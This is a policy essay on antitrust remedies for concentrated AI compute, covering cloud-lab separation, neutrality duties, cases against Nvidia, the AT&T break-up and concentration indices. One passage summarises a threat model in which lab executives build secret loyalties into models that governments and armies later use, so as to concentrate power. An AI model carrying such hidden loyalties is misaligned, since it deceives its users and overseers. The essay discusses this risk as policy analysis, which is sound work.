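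Integration can raise prices too. Benzina (2019), in *Cloud Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, warned that a powerful infrastructure provider could squeeze the margins of companies that compete with its own software, or make customers buy its infrastructure and software together. A merged company may charge its own customers less while charging its rivals more, and the net effect on prices depends on how much the rivals rely on it.

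The loss of funding is a more serious objection, given how much the labs in the FTC's study relied on cloud companies for money and compute. By Khan's reasoning, the same funding is also a reason for separation, because profits from one market let a company buy its way into the next. Without cloud profits, Amazon might stop funding Nova, which would leave customers with one fewer model to choose from. OpenAI and Anthropic would be in less danger, since OpenAI at least has raised billions from other investors, and a parent company that gave up its cloud could still invest. The risk is greatest for a young lab that needs several years of compute before it can sell anything. The neutrality section would also ban the free cloud credits that many startups rely on.

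In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Minnesota Law Review, 2026), Goldstein and Salib argue more broadly for leaving the market alone. They rely on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that companies innovate most when they face enough competition to stay alert but can still profit from a discovery. Goldstein and Salib say that about four labs compete at the frontier, and that other developers release free or cheap models of similar quality roughly six months later. On this account, a leader earns high profits for a short period, which rewards its investment, and must then improve again. Goldstein and Salib think that today's concentration might be close to ideal, and that the best policy for now might be to do nothing.

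Their argument is hard to apply to separation because they study only the market for models, not cloud, chips or vertical integration. They say that chips and cloud look substantially more concentrated than models, and they warn that a company at another stage of the supply chain could capture the gains from AI. If a cloud company uses its position to take most of a lab's profit, the lab has less reason to innovate, which is the problem they want to avoid. They object most strongly to utility-style control of prices and quality, and find measures that add competitors more compatible with their view. They also point out that Google's move into chip design created a challenger to Nvidia. A rule that discouraged such moves could therefore strengthen the most concentrated part of the chain. But a separated Google Cloud would still want cheaper chips than Nvidia's, and would have more potential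 customers for them.

Supporters of separation reply that shareholders might gain. Ramzanali cites investors and former executives who have argued for years that the clouds would be worth more on their own. Stock markets often value a group of unrelated businesses at less than the sum of its parts. An independent cloud could also attract customers who dislike buying from a competitor, such as a retailer that avoids Amazon. These are forecasts, and many were made before the AI boom, when the businesses had less to do with each other. None of the three companies has chosen a spin-off, which is odd if it would be so clearly profitable. Managers may prefer to run a larger company, but they may also know that the parts are worth more together.

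Vipra and West (2023), in *Comments on the Business Practices of Cloud Computing Providers*, expected separation to benefit safety. They argued that competition to lead in both cloud and AI was driving companies to release products without enough testing, and that separation would reduce the pressure to be first. A cloud company without models would have none to release too early, but its former model team would still compete with every other lab, and might face more competitors if compute became easier to get.

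### Equal treatment without a break-up

A neutrality duty requires a cloud company to accept any customer and treat similar customers alike, without changing ownership. American law imposed such duties on railways in 1887 and on telephone companies in 1934. The blueprint combines neutrality with separation, but Congress could pass the neutrality section without the rest.

Under that section, a cloud company could not give scarce chips first to its own model team or to a lab it had invested in. It could not use what it learned from hosting a customer to develop a competing product. It would have to publish its prices, its reasons for refusing service and its policy on who gets priority. These rules would address most of the conduct in the FTC's study without dividing any data centres.

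Neutrality appeals to people who think that integration has benefits, or who doubt that a legislature will vote for a break-up. In Europe it might not need a new law. Manganelli (2026), in *Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, argues that once the Commission had designated a cloud as a gatekeeper, it could build a duty of "cloud neutrality" from an article of the Digital Markets Act that protects users' freedom to switch between applications. The model would be telecommunications, where a dominant network owner may have to offer competitors the same price, technical conditions and waiting times as its own retail business. This reading stretches the article's wording, and the companies would surely challenge it. The Act's explicit duty of fair and reasonable access covers app stores, search engines and social networks but not the cloud, and Manganelli suggests amending that duty.

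Requiring equal prices protects outside labs less than it seems to when the supplier owns one of its customers. If Google Cloud charged both Gemini's team and an outside lab $5 an hour for a chip that costs $2 to run, the outside lab would pay $3 an hour above cost. Gemini's team would pay the same markup, but to another part of Google. A regulator would therefore have to check whether the price was too high as well as whether it was equal, which leads towards the price control that Goldstein and Salib oppose. After separation, Gemini's developer would be paying the markup to another company, so it would bargain as hard as any other customer.

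A duty to treat customers equally is also hard to apply when chips are scarce. Suppose three customers each want 100,000 chips and the cloud company has only 100,000. If each gets a third, none may be able to train the model it planned. A queue would favour whoever asked first, and an auction would favour the richest. The blueprint requires equal treatment only for "similarly situated" users, and a cloud company could claim that a startup with uncertain funding is not in the same situation as a lab with a ten-year contract. A workable duty needs an allocation rule that outsiders can check, such as a published waiting list with a share reserved for smaller customers.

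Enforcement often depends on complaints, but Narechania and Sitaraman point out that a business may be afraid to report a supplier it cannot do without. A regulator could reduce this problem by auditing the compute queue directly, though it would need engineers who understand how large clusters work.

Separation alone would leave problems that neutrality requirements could address. An independent cloud company might sign a long exclusive contract with its former model team and recreate much of the old arrangement. Conflicts of interest would also remain between model and application businesses, which the blueprint does not separate. Ramzanali and Rajan give the example of Harvey, a legal software company that uses OpenAI's models and has received money from OpenAI's startup fund. OpenAI therefore has a reason to treat Harvey better than other legal software companies.

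The duty to serve all comers needs limits so that a cloud company can refuse a dangerous customer. Ramzanali's explanation of the blueprint protects customers who seek "lawful and reasonable use", but the sample bill omits those words. A cloud company that turned away a lab for ignoring basic security would have to argue that the lab was not similarly situated to its other customers.

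## Enforcing competition law against chip makers

Breaking up the big cloud companies would leave Nvidia, their main supplier, intact. Nvidia has about 86 percent of the AI chip market by Akimitsu's figures, so a separated cloud company would still pay Nvidia's prices and pass them on to the labs. Authorities in the United States, Europe and China are examining how Nvidia uses that position and which companies it buys.

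### Where Nvidia's power comes from

Some of Nvidia's market position comes from making good chips, which no competition law forbids. Nvidia told Bloomberg in 2024 that it "wins on merit", according to Engadget's *NVIDIA is reportedly in the spotlight of the DoJ's AI antitrust probe*.

Software makes that lead harder to erode. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a set of programming tools and ready-made routines that Nvidia has built up since 2007. A company whose programs use CUDA has to translate and retune them before they run well on a chip from AMD, Nvidia's closest direct competitor. Switching to an equally fast, cheaper chip may therefore not be worthwhile. The French competition authority warned in 2024 that the AI industry depended on CUDA (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*).

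Nvidia also sells the cables and switches that connect thousands of chips into one cluster. Competitors told the US Justice Department in 2024 that Nvidia limited how many chips some customers could buy unless they also bought other Nvidia products. Data Center Dynamics' *US DOJ opens two antitrust probes into Nvidia* adds that even Microsoft reportedly feared slower chip deliveries if it bought its cables elsewhere. These are allegations by interested parties, but when chips are scarce, a supplier can pressure customers without a contract term because they know it decides how soon they get their chips.

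Finally, Nvidia invests in companies that use its chips, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A lab that Nvidia has funded may be less willing to help a competing chip succeed.

The best evidence against this is that the richest customers have found alternatives. Google trains Gemini on chips it designed with Broadcom, and Anthropic uses Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's. AMD has signed deals worth billions of dollars with several labs and cloud companies. Small developers are probably more locked into CUDA than frontier labs, which can pay engineers to rewrite their software. However, most of the alternatives belong to hyperscalers. A lab that moves to Amazon's chips to rely less on Nvidia has to run them in Amazon's cloud, which makes it more dependent on a company that sells competing models.

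### The open cases

| Authority | Subject | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | Nvidia's sales practices and investments | Under investigation since the Biden administration |
| US Justice Department | Purchase of Hugging Face | Asking questions, with no court challenge |
| US Justice Department | Licensing deal with Groq, a chip startup | Has sent Nvidia a formal demand for information |
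| EU General Court | The European Commission's review of the Run:ai purchase | Ruling due on 16 December 2026 |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Arm's chip designs | Reported investigation, May 2026 |
| French competition authority | Nvidia's conduct | Near its end in July 2026, with no date for a decision |
| Chinese market regulator | Conditions on an earlier Nvidia purchase | Preliminary finding against Nvidia, September 2025 |

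Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and it expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. US Justice Department officials want to know whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI, and whether Nvidia could use the platform to hurt competitors (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). The department had not publicly issued a "second request" by 29 October (方, 2026, *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*). A second request is a demand for detailed documents that stops the companies from closing a deal until they have answered it.

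Hugging Face makes no chips, so the concern is that Nvidia could use the platform to steer developers toward its own. More than 18 million people use Hugging Face, many of them to find models and the software to run them. Nvidia has promised that developers will not need its hardware, as Taha (2026) reports in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*. It could keep that promise and still give its chips new features first or make them the default. European regulators are looking at the same pledge, although no European authority appears to have opened a formal review. Bologa quotes ten civil society groups who fear that Europe would exchange dependence on a few companies' models for dependence on one company's chips.

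The wider American investigation could matter more for the price of compute. 鲍 reports in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* that officials have asked whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq's processors. If officials can prove it, they would have evidence that Nvidia used its strength in one market to enter others. The FTC would need the same kind of evidence against Microsoft. The Justice Department has said it will keep prioritising the advancement of "Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. That suggests it may not want a long fight with the leading American chip company, but its staff have kept the investigation going through a change of president.

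French investigators searched Nvidia's offices in September 2023 as part of an inquiry into cloud computing and later opened a separate case on the company. A decision in that case would be one of the first in Europe on how a dominant AI chip maker is allowed to behave.

The Chinese case concerns Mellanox, the Israeli company from which Nvidia got much of its networking business. China's regulator approved the purchase in 2020 on condition that Nvidia did not tie its chips to Mellanox's equipment and kept supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. In December 2024 the regulator opened an investigation into whether Nvidia had broken these conditions. By then American export controls barred Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, so it could hardly have satisfied both governments. According to Arab News' *Nvidia agreed to 'non public' conditions with China to get key technology* (2026),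 Nvidia has since testified that it also accepted unpublished conditions from Chinese regulators to win approval for an Israeli acquisition, presumably Mellanox. Secret conditions are a poor model for other authorities because customers and competitors cannot report breaches of terms they have not seen.

Arm licenses designs for central processing units, the general-purpose processors that work alongside AI chips in a data centre. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all use its designs. The FTC is reportedly investigating whether Arm is exploiting its control of those designs while it competes in data-centre chips itself. When Nvidia tried to buy Arm for $40 billion, Fortune (2021) described complaints from half the technology industry. Many feared that the owner of the designs would start competing with its licensees. Nvidia dropped the bid in 2022 after the FTC sued, but Arm has now created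 much the same conflict without a merger.

### Deals that merger law may miss

The size tests that kept Amazon's partnership with Anthropic out of British merger review can also miss killer acquisitions, in which a large company buys a possible future competitor before it has much revenue. American law is less likely to miss them because its notification rules depend mainly on the value of a deal. Nvidia must notify US regulators of a $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face however little Hugging Face earns, while in the EU those earnings are too low to meet the normal turnover threshold.

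Nvidia bought Run:ai, an Israeli startup whose software divides work among AI chips so that fewer of them sit idle, for $700 million. The purchase met neither the EU's merger-review thresholds nor Italy's, but the Italian authority used its power to "call in" smaller deals that threaten competition, then referred the case to the European Commission. The Commission cleared the purchase without conditions because customers had other software to choose from and Nvidia could not make its chips incompatible with that software, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Approves Nvidia's Proposed Acquisition of Run:ai*.

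Nvidia sued anyway, in January 2025. Four months earlier, in a case about the biotechnology company Illumina, the EU's top court had ruled that a country with its own merger rules can only refer a deal it has the power to review. Nvidia argues that Italy's power does not count because it is loosely defined and discretionary, and that Italy made its request too late, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-15/25* (2025). Norton Rose Fulbright's *Nvidia/Run:AI referral* gives some support to the first argument, because companies cannot easily predict which small deals an authority will call in. But judges at the March 2026 hearing asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in before Italian courts, as Boyce (2026) reports in *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in*.

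The ruling matters for later deals. It will not undo the Run:ai purchase, which the Commission has already approved. If Nvidia wins, several countries might each have to review the same purchase on a different timetable, which an Irish official called a "huge headache" in Boyce's *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says* (2026). European authorities would still have some options for Hugging Face. Germany and Austria can review a deal because of its price if the target does enough business there, and Nvidia's argument about discretionary powers would not apply to a fixed threshold. The EU's top court also ruled in 2023, in a French case called Towercast, that a national authority can treat a dominant company's purchase as an abuse if the deal escaped merger review.

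None of these routes clearly covers a company that licenses a competitor's technology and hires its staff without buying the competitor itself. In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired several of its executives, including its founder. Groq had been one of the more credible challengers in inference, the running of trained models to answer users. Reuters put the price at $17 billion, according to Méndez, while other reports say $20 billion. Groq still exists and can license its technology to others, but has had to raise new money to rebuild. Nvidia made a similar deal with Poolside, an AI developer, paying $6 billion for a licence and hiring 109 people, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*.

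Merger law usually asks who controls a company, and a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control. The Justice Department would have to show that the arrangement worked as a merger. The CMA's treatment of Microsoft and Inflection shows that an authority can judge such a deal by its substance rather than its form, but American notification rules are more formal. The maximum fine for failing to notify a merger is also small, at a little over $50,000 a day. A year's delay would cost Nvidia about $19 million, or roughly a thousandth of what it paid. The department would probably not seek to reverse the deal. Requiring companies to report large licences that come with a transfer of key staff would do more to close this gap in merger law than a fine would.

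### What the remedies would change

A ban on tying would let customers buy Nvidia's chips without its networking equipment or software. It would have to cover discounts as well as refusals to sell the chips alone. Suppose Nvidia charged $30,000 for a chip and $5,000 for its networking equipment, but only $32,000 for both. A competitor would have to sell its networking equipment for $2,000 to match the package. If the equipment cost $3,000 to make, even a competitor as efficient as Nvidia would lose $1,000 on every sale. But Nvidia could withdraw the discount in response to a ban, and its customers would then pay more until new suppliers grew. The main benefit would come later, if independent networking companies survived and made equipment that worked equally well with AMD's chips.

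The EU's case against Intel shows how hard such discounts are to police. In 2009 the European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion for giving computer makers loyalty rebates and for paying them to delay or cancel machines with AMD's processors. The EU's General Court threw out the findings on rebates in 2022 but upheld those on the payments, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU court reduces Intel's fine for naked restrictions in CPU market*. The Commission then imposed a new fine of €376 million, which the court cut by almost 40 percent in December 2025. The proceedings lasted more than 25 years, according to Macfarlanes' *Intel saga may finally be at an end*. Anyone investigating Nvidia would therefore do better to look for explicit demands to avoid a competitor than to rely on the effect of a complicated price list.

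A fair-allocation duty would stop Nvidia from punishing customers who also buy from AMD. Article 19 (2024), a free-expression organisation that opposed the Run:ai deal, argued that Nvidia could decide who got chips and on what terms because buyers had reportedly booked its whole supply for the next year. The duty would not add to the supply of chips, and a badly written one could increase concentration. Nvidia has a reason to favour smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, because the hyperscalers are designing chips to replace its own. A rule that divided chips according to past purchases or ability to pay might give the hyperscalers more of them.

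An open-interface rule would require Nvidia to publish enough technical detail for competitors to run CUDA programs on their own chips, and would bar it from using licence terms to stop them. Programs would still need tuning, since code written around one chip's memory and layout can run slowly on another. The rule could also weaken Nvidia's incentive to improve CUDA if competitors benefited equally from each improvement. Giving Nvidia a head start on new interfaces would preserve some of that incentive. Of all the chip remedies, this one would probably do the most to make AMD a real alternative for ordinary developers, though frontier labs need the rule less.

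Blocking an acquisition mostly prevents new harm. If the Justice Department stopped the Hugging Face deal, Nvidia's chips would cost the same, but developers would keep a distribution platform with no stake in which chip they chose. The department could instead allow the deal and make Nvidia's promise of openness a binding condition. The Open Markets Institute doubted a similar pledge during the Run:ai review, arguing in *Open Markets Urges European Commission to Investigate Nvidia's Planned Acquisition of Run:ai* that technology companies often use the language of open source to strengthen their position. A useful condition would also require Hugging Face to release new features for competing chips at the same time as for Nvidia's, which outsiders could check by comparing release dates.

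Limits on investing in customers would remove a hidden discount similar to the circular spending in the cloud deals. If a chip costs Nvidia $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000, a lab could spend a $4 billion investment from Nvidia on 100,000 chips that cost Nvidia $1 billion. The lab gets cheap compute and Nvidia gets cheap shares, while other customers pay full price. The du Pont judgment closely fits this arrangement because du Pont supplied a company it partly owned. But a ban would remove a source of money for labs that want to depend less on cloud companies. AMD also uses shares to win business. As part of a chip deal in October 2025, it gave OpenAI the right to acquire some of its stock. A rule that applied only to a dominant supplier would leave AMD free to continue.

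### Why TSMC and ASML are harder to reach

The companies Nvidia depends on to make its chips are even more dominant at their own stages of production. Their location only partly explains why Akimitsu considers them beyond the reach of antitrust law. ASML is Dutch, so the European Commission could act against it for abusing a dominant position, and American courts can hear cases about foreign conduct that harms the US market. But an American court would need Taiwan's cooperation to break up TSMC, and Taiwan has a strong incentive to protect its most important company.

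The larger difficulty is that neither company owes its position to an acquisition that an authority could reverse. A court could order ASML to license its patents, but a licensee would still need years to acquire the suppliers and skills to build the machines. Lower prices would also achieve little. Akimitsu points out that such inputs are only a small share of the final product's cost, so the danger is that supply stops altogether. Subsidies for new factories address that danger better than a fine would.

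### Cheaper compute for everyone

A successful chip remedy could lower the price of compute for every developer allowed to buy the chips, careful or careless, whereas the cloud remedies mostly change who gets compute or who owns it. Suppose a chip costs $40,000, and the building, power and networking for it cost another $20,000. A company with $30 billion can install 500,000 chips. If competition cut the chip's price to $25,000, the same budget would pay for about 667,000, a third more.

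The biggest buyers would save the most money. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies account for around half of Nvidia's revenue from its leading AI chips. A chip remedy could therefore weaken Nvidia while making the hyperscalers richer. Google would gain less because it already avoids much of Nvidia's mark-up by designing its own chips. Cheaper Nvidia chips would do more for OpenAI, Meta and smaller labs, and would narrow Google's advantage. Amazon and Microsoft might also respond by spending less on their own chips, which would leave Nvidia with fewer challengers.

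These effects depend on an increase in chip production. AMD and Google also rely on TSMC, so if its factories are full, a customer who switches from Nvidia to AMD is still waiting for the same production lines. Buyers would keep bidding against each other, and the price of compute might hardly fall. Much of Nvidia's profit would go instead to TSMC, or to cloud companies that bought chips cheaply and rented them out at high prices because compute was still scarce. A chip remedy would lower prices for labs only as TSMC and the memory makers added capacity, and new factories take years to build.

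## Judging whether a remedy would weaken the dominant firms

Cheaper chips would save the largest cloud companies money and could leave them just as dominant. Whether that counts as failure depends on what the remedy was for. A company with a lot of compute can have power over its rivals, its customers and governments, and a remedy that reduces its power over one group may not reduce its power over the others.

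### The case for dispersing power

Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) makes the commercial argument, warning that whoever controls scarce compute can decide whose models compete. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one commenter predicts that incumbents could use exclusive supply and control of compute to make new labs close or sell themselves cheaply. This is an opinion, but the FTC's documents show a milder case, in which a startup got lower priority for chips than a large partner.

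Economic power can also become political power. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argued in 2017 that market power gives a company the means and a motive to seek political influence, which it can then use to protect its market. Sitaraman and Narechania, in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, add that a few AI companies could shape the information people see as well as lobby. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, expect economies of scale to push the market for models towards concentration, and discuss how this could lead to an unprecedented accumulation of power as AI becomes more capable.

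*Extreme power concentration*, published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes how far AI could concentrate power. Leaders of large projects now have to convince many workers that the project is at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. If AI systems did the work, whoever controlled them would not need to persuade a workforce. A lab that automated its own research might also pull far ahead of its rivals, and its executives could then build secret loyalties into models that governments and armies later used. Or AI companies might come to pay most of a government's taxes, and the government would lose its self-interested reason to look after everyone else.

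Millions of AI workers would need chips as well as a model. If an independent cloud company owned the chips, it could refuse to run the workers. This seems to me the best argument for separation as a way to limit a lab's power, although it assumes that the cloud company would notice the danger and be willing to cut off one of its largest customers.

80,000 Hours is unsure how likely the scenario is, because automated research might speed up progress only briefly, or commercial competition might give many actors similar systems. It also warns that badly executed attempts to prevent concentration could backfire.

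### The case for large national firms

Some people want to keep the big companies intact because the United States is competing with China. Frontier data centres cost tens of billions of dollars, and a break-up could delay their construction. A government may also find it easier to work with a few large suppliers on military projects than with dozens of small ones.

AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business for most of the twentieth century, benefited from this argument. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its equipment manufacturer. The Defense Department relied on Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, for work such as radar, and helped AT&T get the case frozen during the Korean War. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that the Secretary of Defense then wrote that separation would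 be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". The case ended in 1956 with AT&T intact. The Defense Department pressed for a settlement again in the next case, but the antitrust chief, William Baxter, refused, and AT&T agreed to a break-up in 1982.

Brookings replies that companies need strong competition at home before they can compete abroad. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* points out that the large technology companies have tied their futures to a strategy of national dominance. Their argument may still be right, but their interest in it is a reason to ask exactly what harm a remedy would do. Separating Google's cloud from Gemini could interrupt funding or slow construction, though the existing chips would remain. American companies have some room for delay in compute because they own far more AI chips than Chinese companies do, but less in models because Chinese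 labs have stayed close to the frontier despite having fewer chips.

*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), by the Washington national security think tank CNAS, describes risks from both concentration and decentralisation. If one AI provider became too big to fail, the government might lose much of its power to protect national security. In a very decentralised market, it would struggle to control who could use powerful AI and to get companies to agree on safety practices. CNAS bases this on scenarios and interviews rather than measurements, and does not claim that any particular market structure would be best. It asks policymakers to define acceptable levels of concentration and to clarify when companies may share safety information. Without a definition of acceptable concentration, advocates of opposing remedies can both cite CNAS in support.

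### What the index would show

If Amazon, Microsoft and Google had all spun off their cloud businesses in late 2025, the three new companies would have kept the same market shares. The concentration index for cloud computing, which is the sum of the squared market shares, would therefore have stayed at 1,410.

To lower it, an authority would have to split a cloud company itself. If it cut Amazon's cloud, with its 29 percent share, into equal halves, the two new companies would contribute

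14.5² + 14.5² = 420.5

instead of 841. The index would fall by about 420 points, to 990, which is equivalent to ten equal firms instead of seven. Halving a company with a share s always lowers the index by s²/2, so the same operation on Google's cloud would lower it by only about 85 points. By the third quarter of 2026 Amazon's share had fallen to 26 percent, and halving its cloud would have lowered the index by 338.

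An index of chip ownership would give a different result. If a remedy divided Google's 25 percent of the world's AI chips equally between Google and an independent cloud company, the two together would contribute about 313 points, instead of the 625 Google contributes now, and the index would fall from roughly 1,200 to 900.

Even this might not weaken Google much at the frontier, because Ramzanali's blueprint exempts compute that a company does not rent out. Google, Meta and SpaceX could each still own both a frontier lab and enough chips to supply it, and OpenAI could join them if it built its own data centres. For anyone who fears that a small group will use AI to seize power, the exemption is the blueprint's most serious weakness.

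Vertical separation would remove some advantages that neither index measures. Amazon could no longer pay for Nova out of cloud profits, and its model team would lose any privileged access to Amazon's chips. At present, one board can move 100,000 chips from outside customers to the company's own lab. After separation, that would take a contract between two companies with different boards. At first, however, the two companies would have the same shareholders, who might want them to favour each other.

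### What happened to AT&T

AT&T is the best precedent because the government tried a conduct remedy in 1956 and a structural one in 1984. AT&T's operating companies ran most local telephone networks and bought nearly all their equipment from Western Electric, so a competing manufacturer would have had almost no buyers even for a better telephone.

The 1956 decree made AT&T license 7,820 existing patents free of charge, about 1.3 percent of all American patents in force, and kept it out of other industries. Watzinger and colleagues matched 4,533 of these patents with 70,180 others from the same year and technology class that other inventors had cited equally often before the lawsuit. They counted how often later patents from other companies cited each group. Over the first five years, citations of AT&T's patents rose by 17 percent relative to the comparison group. More than two-thirds of the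 increase came from small and young companies and individual inventors.

But there was no such increase in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Competitors could now use AT&T's technology, but its operating companies still refused to connect telephones that Western Electric had not made. The gains came in industries where AT&T did not control the customers. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later said that the lawsuit had allowed the independent chip industry "to really get started".

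The structural remedy separated AT&T from the local networks that bought equipment from its subsidiary, Western Electric. The networks became seven regional companies on 1 January 1984. The decree banned these companies from making equipment and required them to give every long-distance company equal access. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) reports that Western Electric's share of the former Bell System's equipment purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986. The number of American companies making telephone and telegraph equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

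Watzinger and Schnitzer also compared patents in 232 technology groups where AT&T had been active with patents in 6,144 related groups where it had not. Patenting followed almost the same path in both sets until AT&T agreed to the break-up. It then rose by 19 percent in AT&T's fields relative to the others (95 percent confidence interval: 7 to 31 percent), or 1,065 extra patents a year. About 63 percent of the increase came from companies that already had patents, and the rest from possible newcomers.

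Watzinger and Schnitzer tested the widespread fear that the break-up would ruin Bell Labs by comparing AT&T and its successors with a statistical stand-in for an unbroken AT&T, built from the patent records of IBM, Kodak and General Electric. AT&T and its successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than the stand-in, or 24 percent fewer, but a larger number of highly cited patents than a similar comparison predicted. Patents are an imperfect measure, because a company can file more of them without inventing more, but research spending in the industry also rose. Oil-related patenting rose by about 15 percent after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911.

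The Microsoft case ended without a break-up. In 2000 a trial judge ordered Microsoft to separate Windows from its other software. An appeals court upheld much of the finding of illegal monopolization in 2001 but threw out the break-up order. Microsoft then settled, agreeing to disclose some technical interfaces and not to punish computer makers for promoting competing software. Windows still dominated personal computers for years, while strong competitors emerged on the web and on phones. It is hard to say how much the settlement helped them, because those markets were new and growing quickly anyway.

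### What carries over to compute

A hyperscaler that competes with the labs it supplies is similar to AT&T, which controlled the networks its competitors needed. AT&T's 1984 break-up also shows that a remedy can work even if a concentration index barely changes. Each regional company kept its local monopoly, so an index of concentration in local telephone service would hardly have changed, but the equipment market opened to competition.

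The 1956 decree suggests that making dominant firms share technology may do little to weaken them if they still control access. If a court made Google license its model designs, a lab that couldn't rent enough chips would gain little. An open-interface rule for Nvidia's CUDA looks more promising, because Nvidia doesn't own most of the companies that might buy AMD's chips instead.

Separating cloud businesses from model development would probably bring smaller gains than the AT&T break-up did in 1984. An equipment manufacturer shut out by AT&T had almost no other customers, while OpenAI and Anthropic can already buy from several clouds. Hundreds of companies could make telephone equipment, but few can raise the money to train a frontier model. The AT&T case also took almost ten years from lawsuit to break-up. Someone worried about AI developers racing each other would see a 19 percent rise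 in frontier research as harmful.

### How market power reaches workers

Market power can harm people who never buy compute. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) modelled a country that imports AI from a single foreign supplier. Businesses that adopt AI stop hiring unskilled workers, who move into other jobs and lower wages there. Each business in the model adopts AI either completely or not at all, so as long as AI is still worth buying, a higher price makes products more expensive without bringing back any jobs. In a standard model, a higher price would help these workers because businesses would hire some of them back. Displaced workers can therefore be harmed when AI arrives and again when its supplier raises the price, which Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm".

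The supplier can charge a usage fee for each unit of AI and an access fee that every business pays once. The country's welfare with AI, divided by its welfare without AI, is

(m₀/m₁)^α × (F/(F + φ))^(α/(σ − 1)) × (Y₁/Y₀)

Here m₀ and Y₀ are the cost of making one unit and national income without AI, and m₁ and Y₁ are the same quantities with AI. F is a licence fee each business pays at home, φ is the access fee, α is the share of spending on the industry that uses AI, and σ measures how readily customers switch between businesses. A usage fee shrinks the first term by raising m₁, and an access fee shrinks the second by reducing the number of businesses. If α is 0.3, σ is 4 and the access fee equals F, half as many businesses survive at a given national income. The second term is then 0.5^0.1, or about 0.93, so the loss of variety alone lowers welfare by about 7 percent. Both fees also send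 money abroad, which lowers Y₁.

If a regulator caps only one of a supplier's two fees, the supplier can raise the other. Similarly, a cloud company could respond to a cap on the hourly price of a chip by demanding larger minimum commitments.

These results come from a simplified model, not from data. They fit a European country that buys American AI better than the United States, where the profits stay. Athey and Scott Morton argue that the model may still be a useful approximation there if those profits don't circulate widely. They also accept that open models and new competitors could hold prices down, and that taking away too much profit could weaken the incentive to develop frontier AI. The model supports adding competitors, or regulating both fees, more clearly than it supports vertical separation, which leaves the number of cloud companies unchanged.

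### Matching the remedy to the power

Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, suggests a way to tell harmful dependence from mere size. The danger is greatest when people need a service, cannot easily replace the provider, cannot see how it makes decisions and have no effective way to challenge them. A second supplier makes the provider easier to replace, while a neutrality duty with published rules and an appeal process makes its decisions easier to see and challenge. Sitaraman and Narechania also propose a public cloud alongside the private ones, which could make a government less dependent on any one company.

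| Power to reduce | Remedies most likely to help | Evidence that they worked |
|---|---|---|
| Starving a competing lab of compute | Separation, a neutrality duty, a ban on exclusivity | Outside labs wait no longer for chips than the cloud company's present or former model team |
| Overcharging customers | More suppliers, switching rules, a ban on tying | Total bills, including minimum commitments, fall relative to the cost of supply |
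| Making a government dependent | More suppliers, a public cloud | The government can move essential work elsewhere within months, and has tested this |
| Training and running frontier AI without outside consent | Separation that also covers compute for a company's own use | Fewer companies own both a frontier lab and enough chips to supply it |

An authority should record these measures before a remedy begins and compare the results with companies or countries that the remedy does not cover, as the AT&T studies did. Otherwise it could easily claim credit for changes that would have happened anyway. For example, Amazon's share of cloud revenue fell by three percentage points in the year to the third quarter of 2026, even though no authority had ordered it to separate anything.

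## Predicting whether more competitors would race harder

The AT&T break-up brought in new equipment makers and sped up invention. People who fear racing worry that a compute remedy would do the same for frontier AI. In most of the mathematical models that economists and AI researchers have built of such a race, the danger grows with the number of developers. But many remedies would hardly change that number, and the models suggest that other things a remedy can change, such as the reward for arriving first, may matter more.

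### How each remedy changes the number of developers

Separation could raise or lower the number of frontier AI developers, or leave it unchanged. The number would stay the same if Google sold its cloud business and kept Gemini, or spun Gemini off. It would fall by one if Amazon stopped funding Nova because it no longer had cloud profits. It might eventually rise by one if an independent cloud company rented a large cluster to a startup that Amazon or Google would have kept waiting. The startup would still have to raise billions of dollars and train a model, so any closures would probably come before any new entrants.

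| Remedy | Number of frontier developers | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Switching rules | Almost no change | Smaller labs may find it easier to sell their models |
| Ban on exclusivity | Almost no change | An established lab can get more compute |
| Block on an investment | Same or fewer | A young lab loses funding |
| Neutrality duty | Same or a few more | Chips move from favoured labs to others |
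| Separation | Fewer, same or more | The cloud company's model team loses privileged compute |
| Chip remedies | Same or a few more | Compute gets cheaper for every lab |

None of these remedies splits a frontier lab in two, which would be the most direct way to add a competitor.

### Teams that cut safety to win

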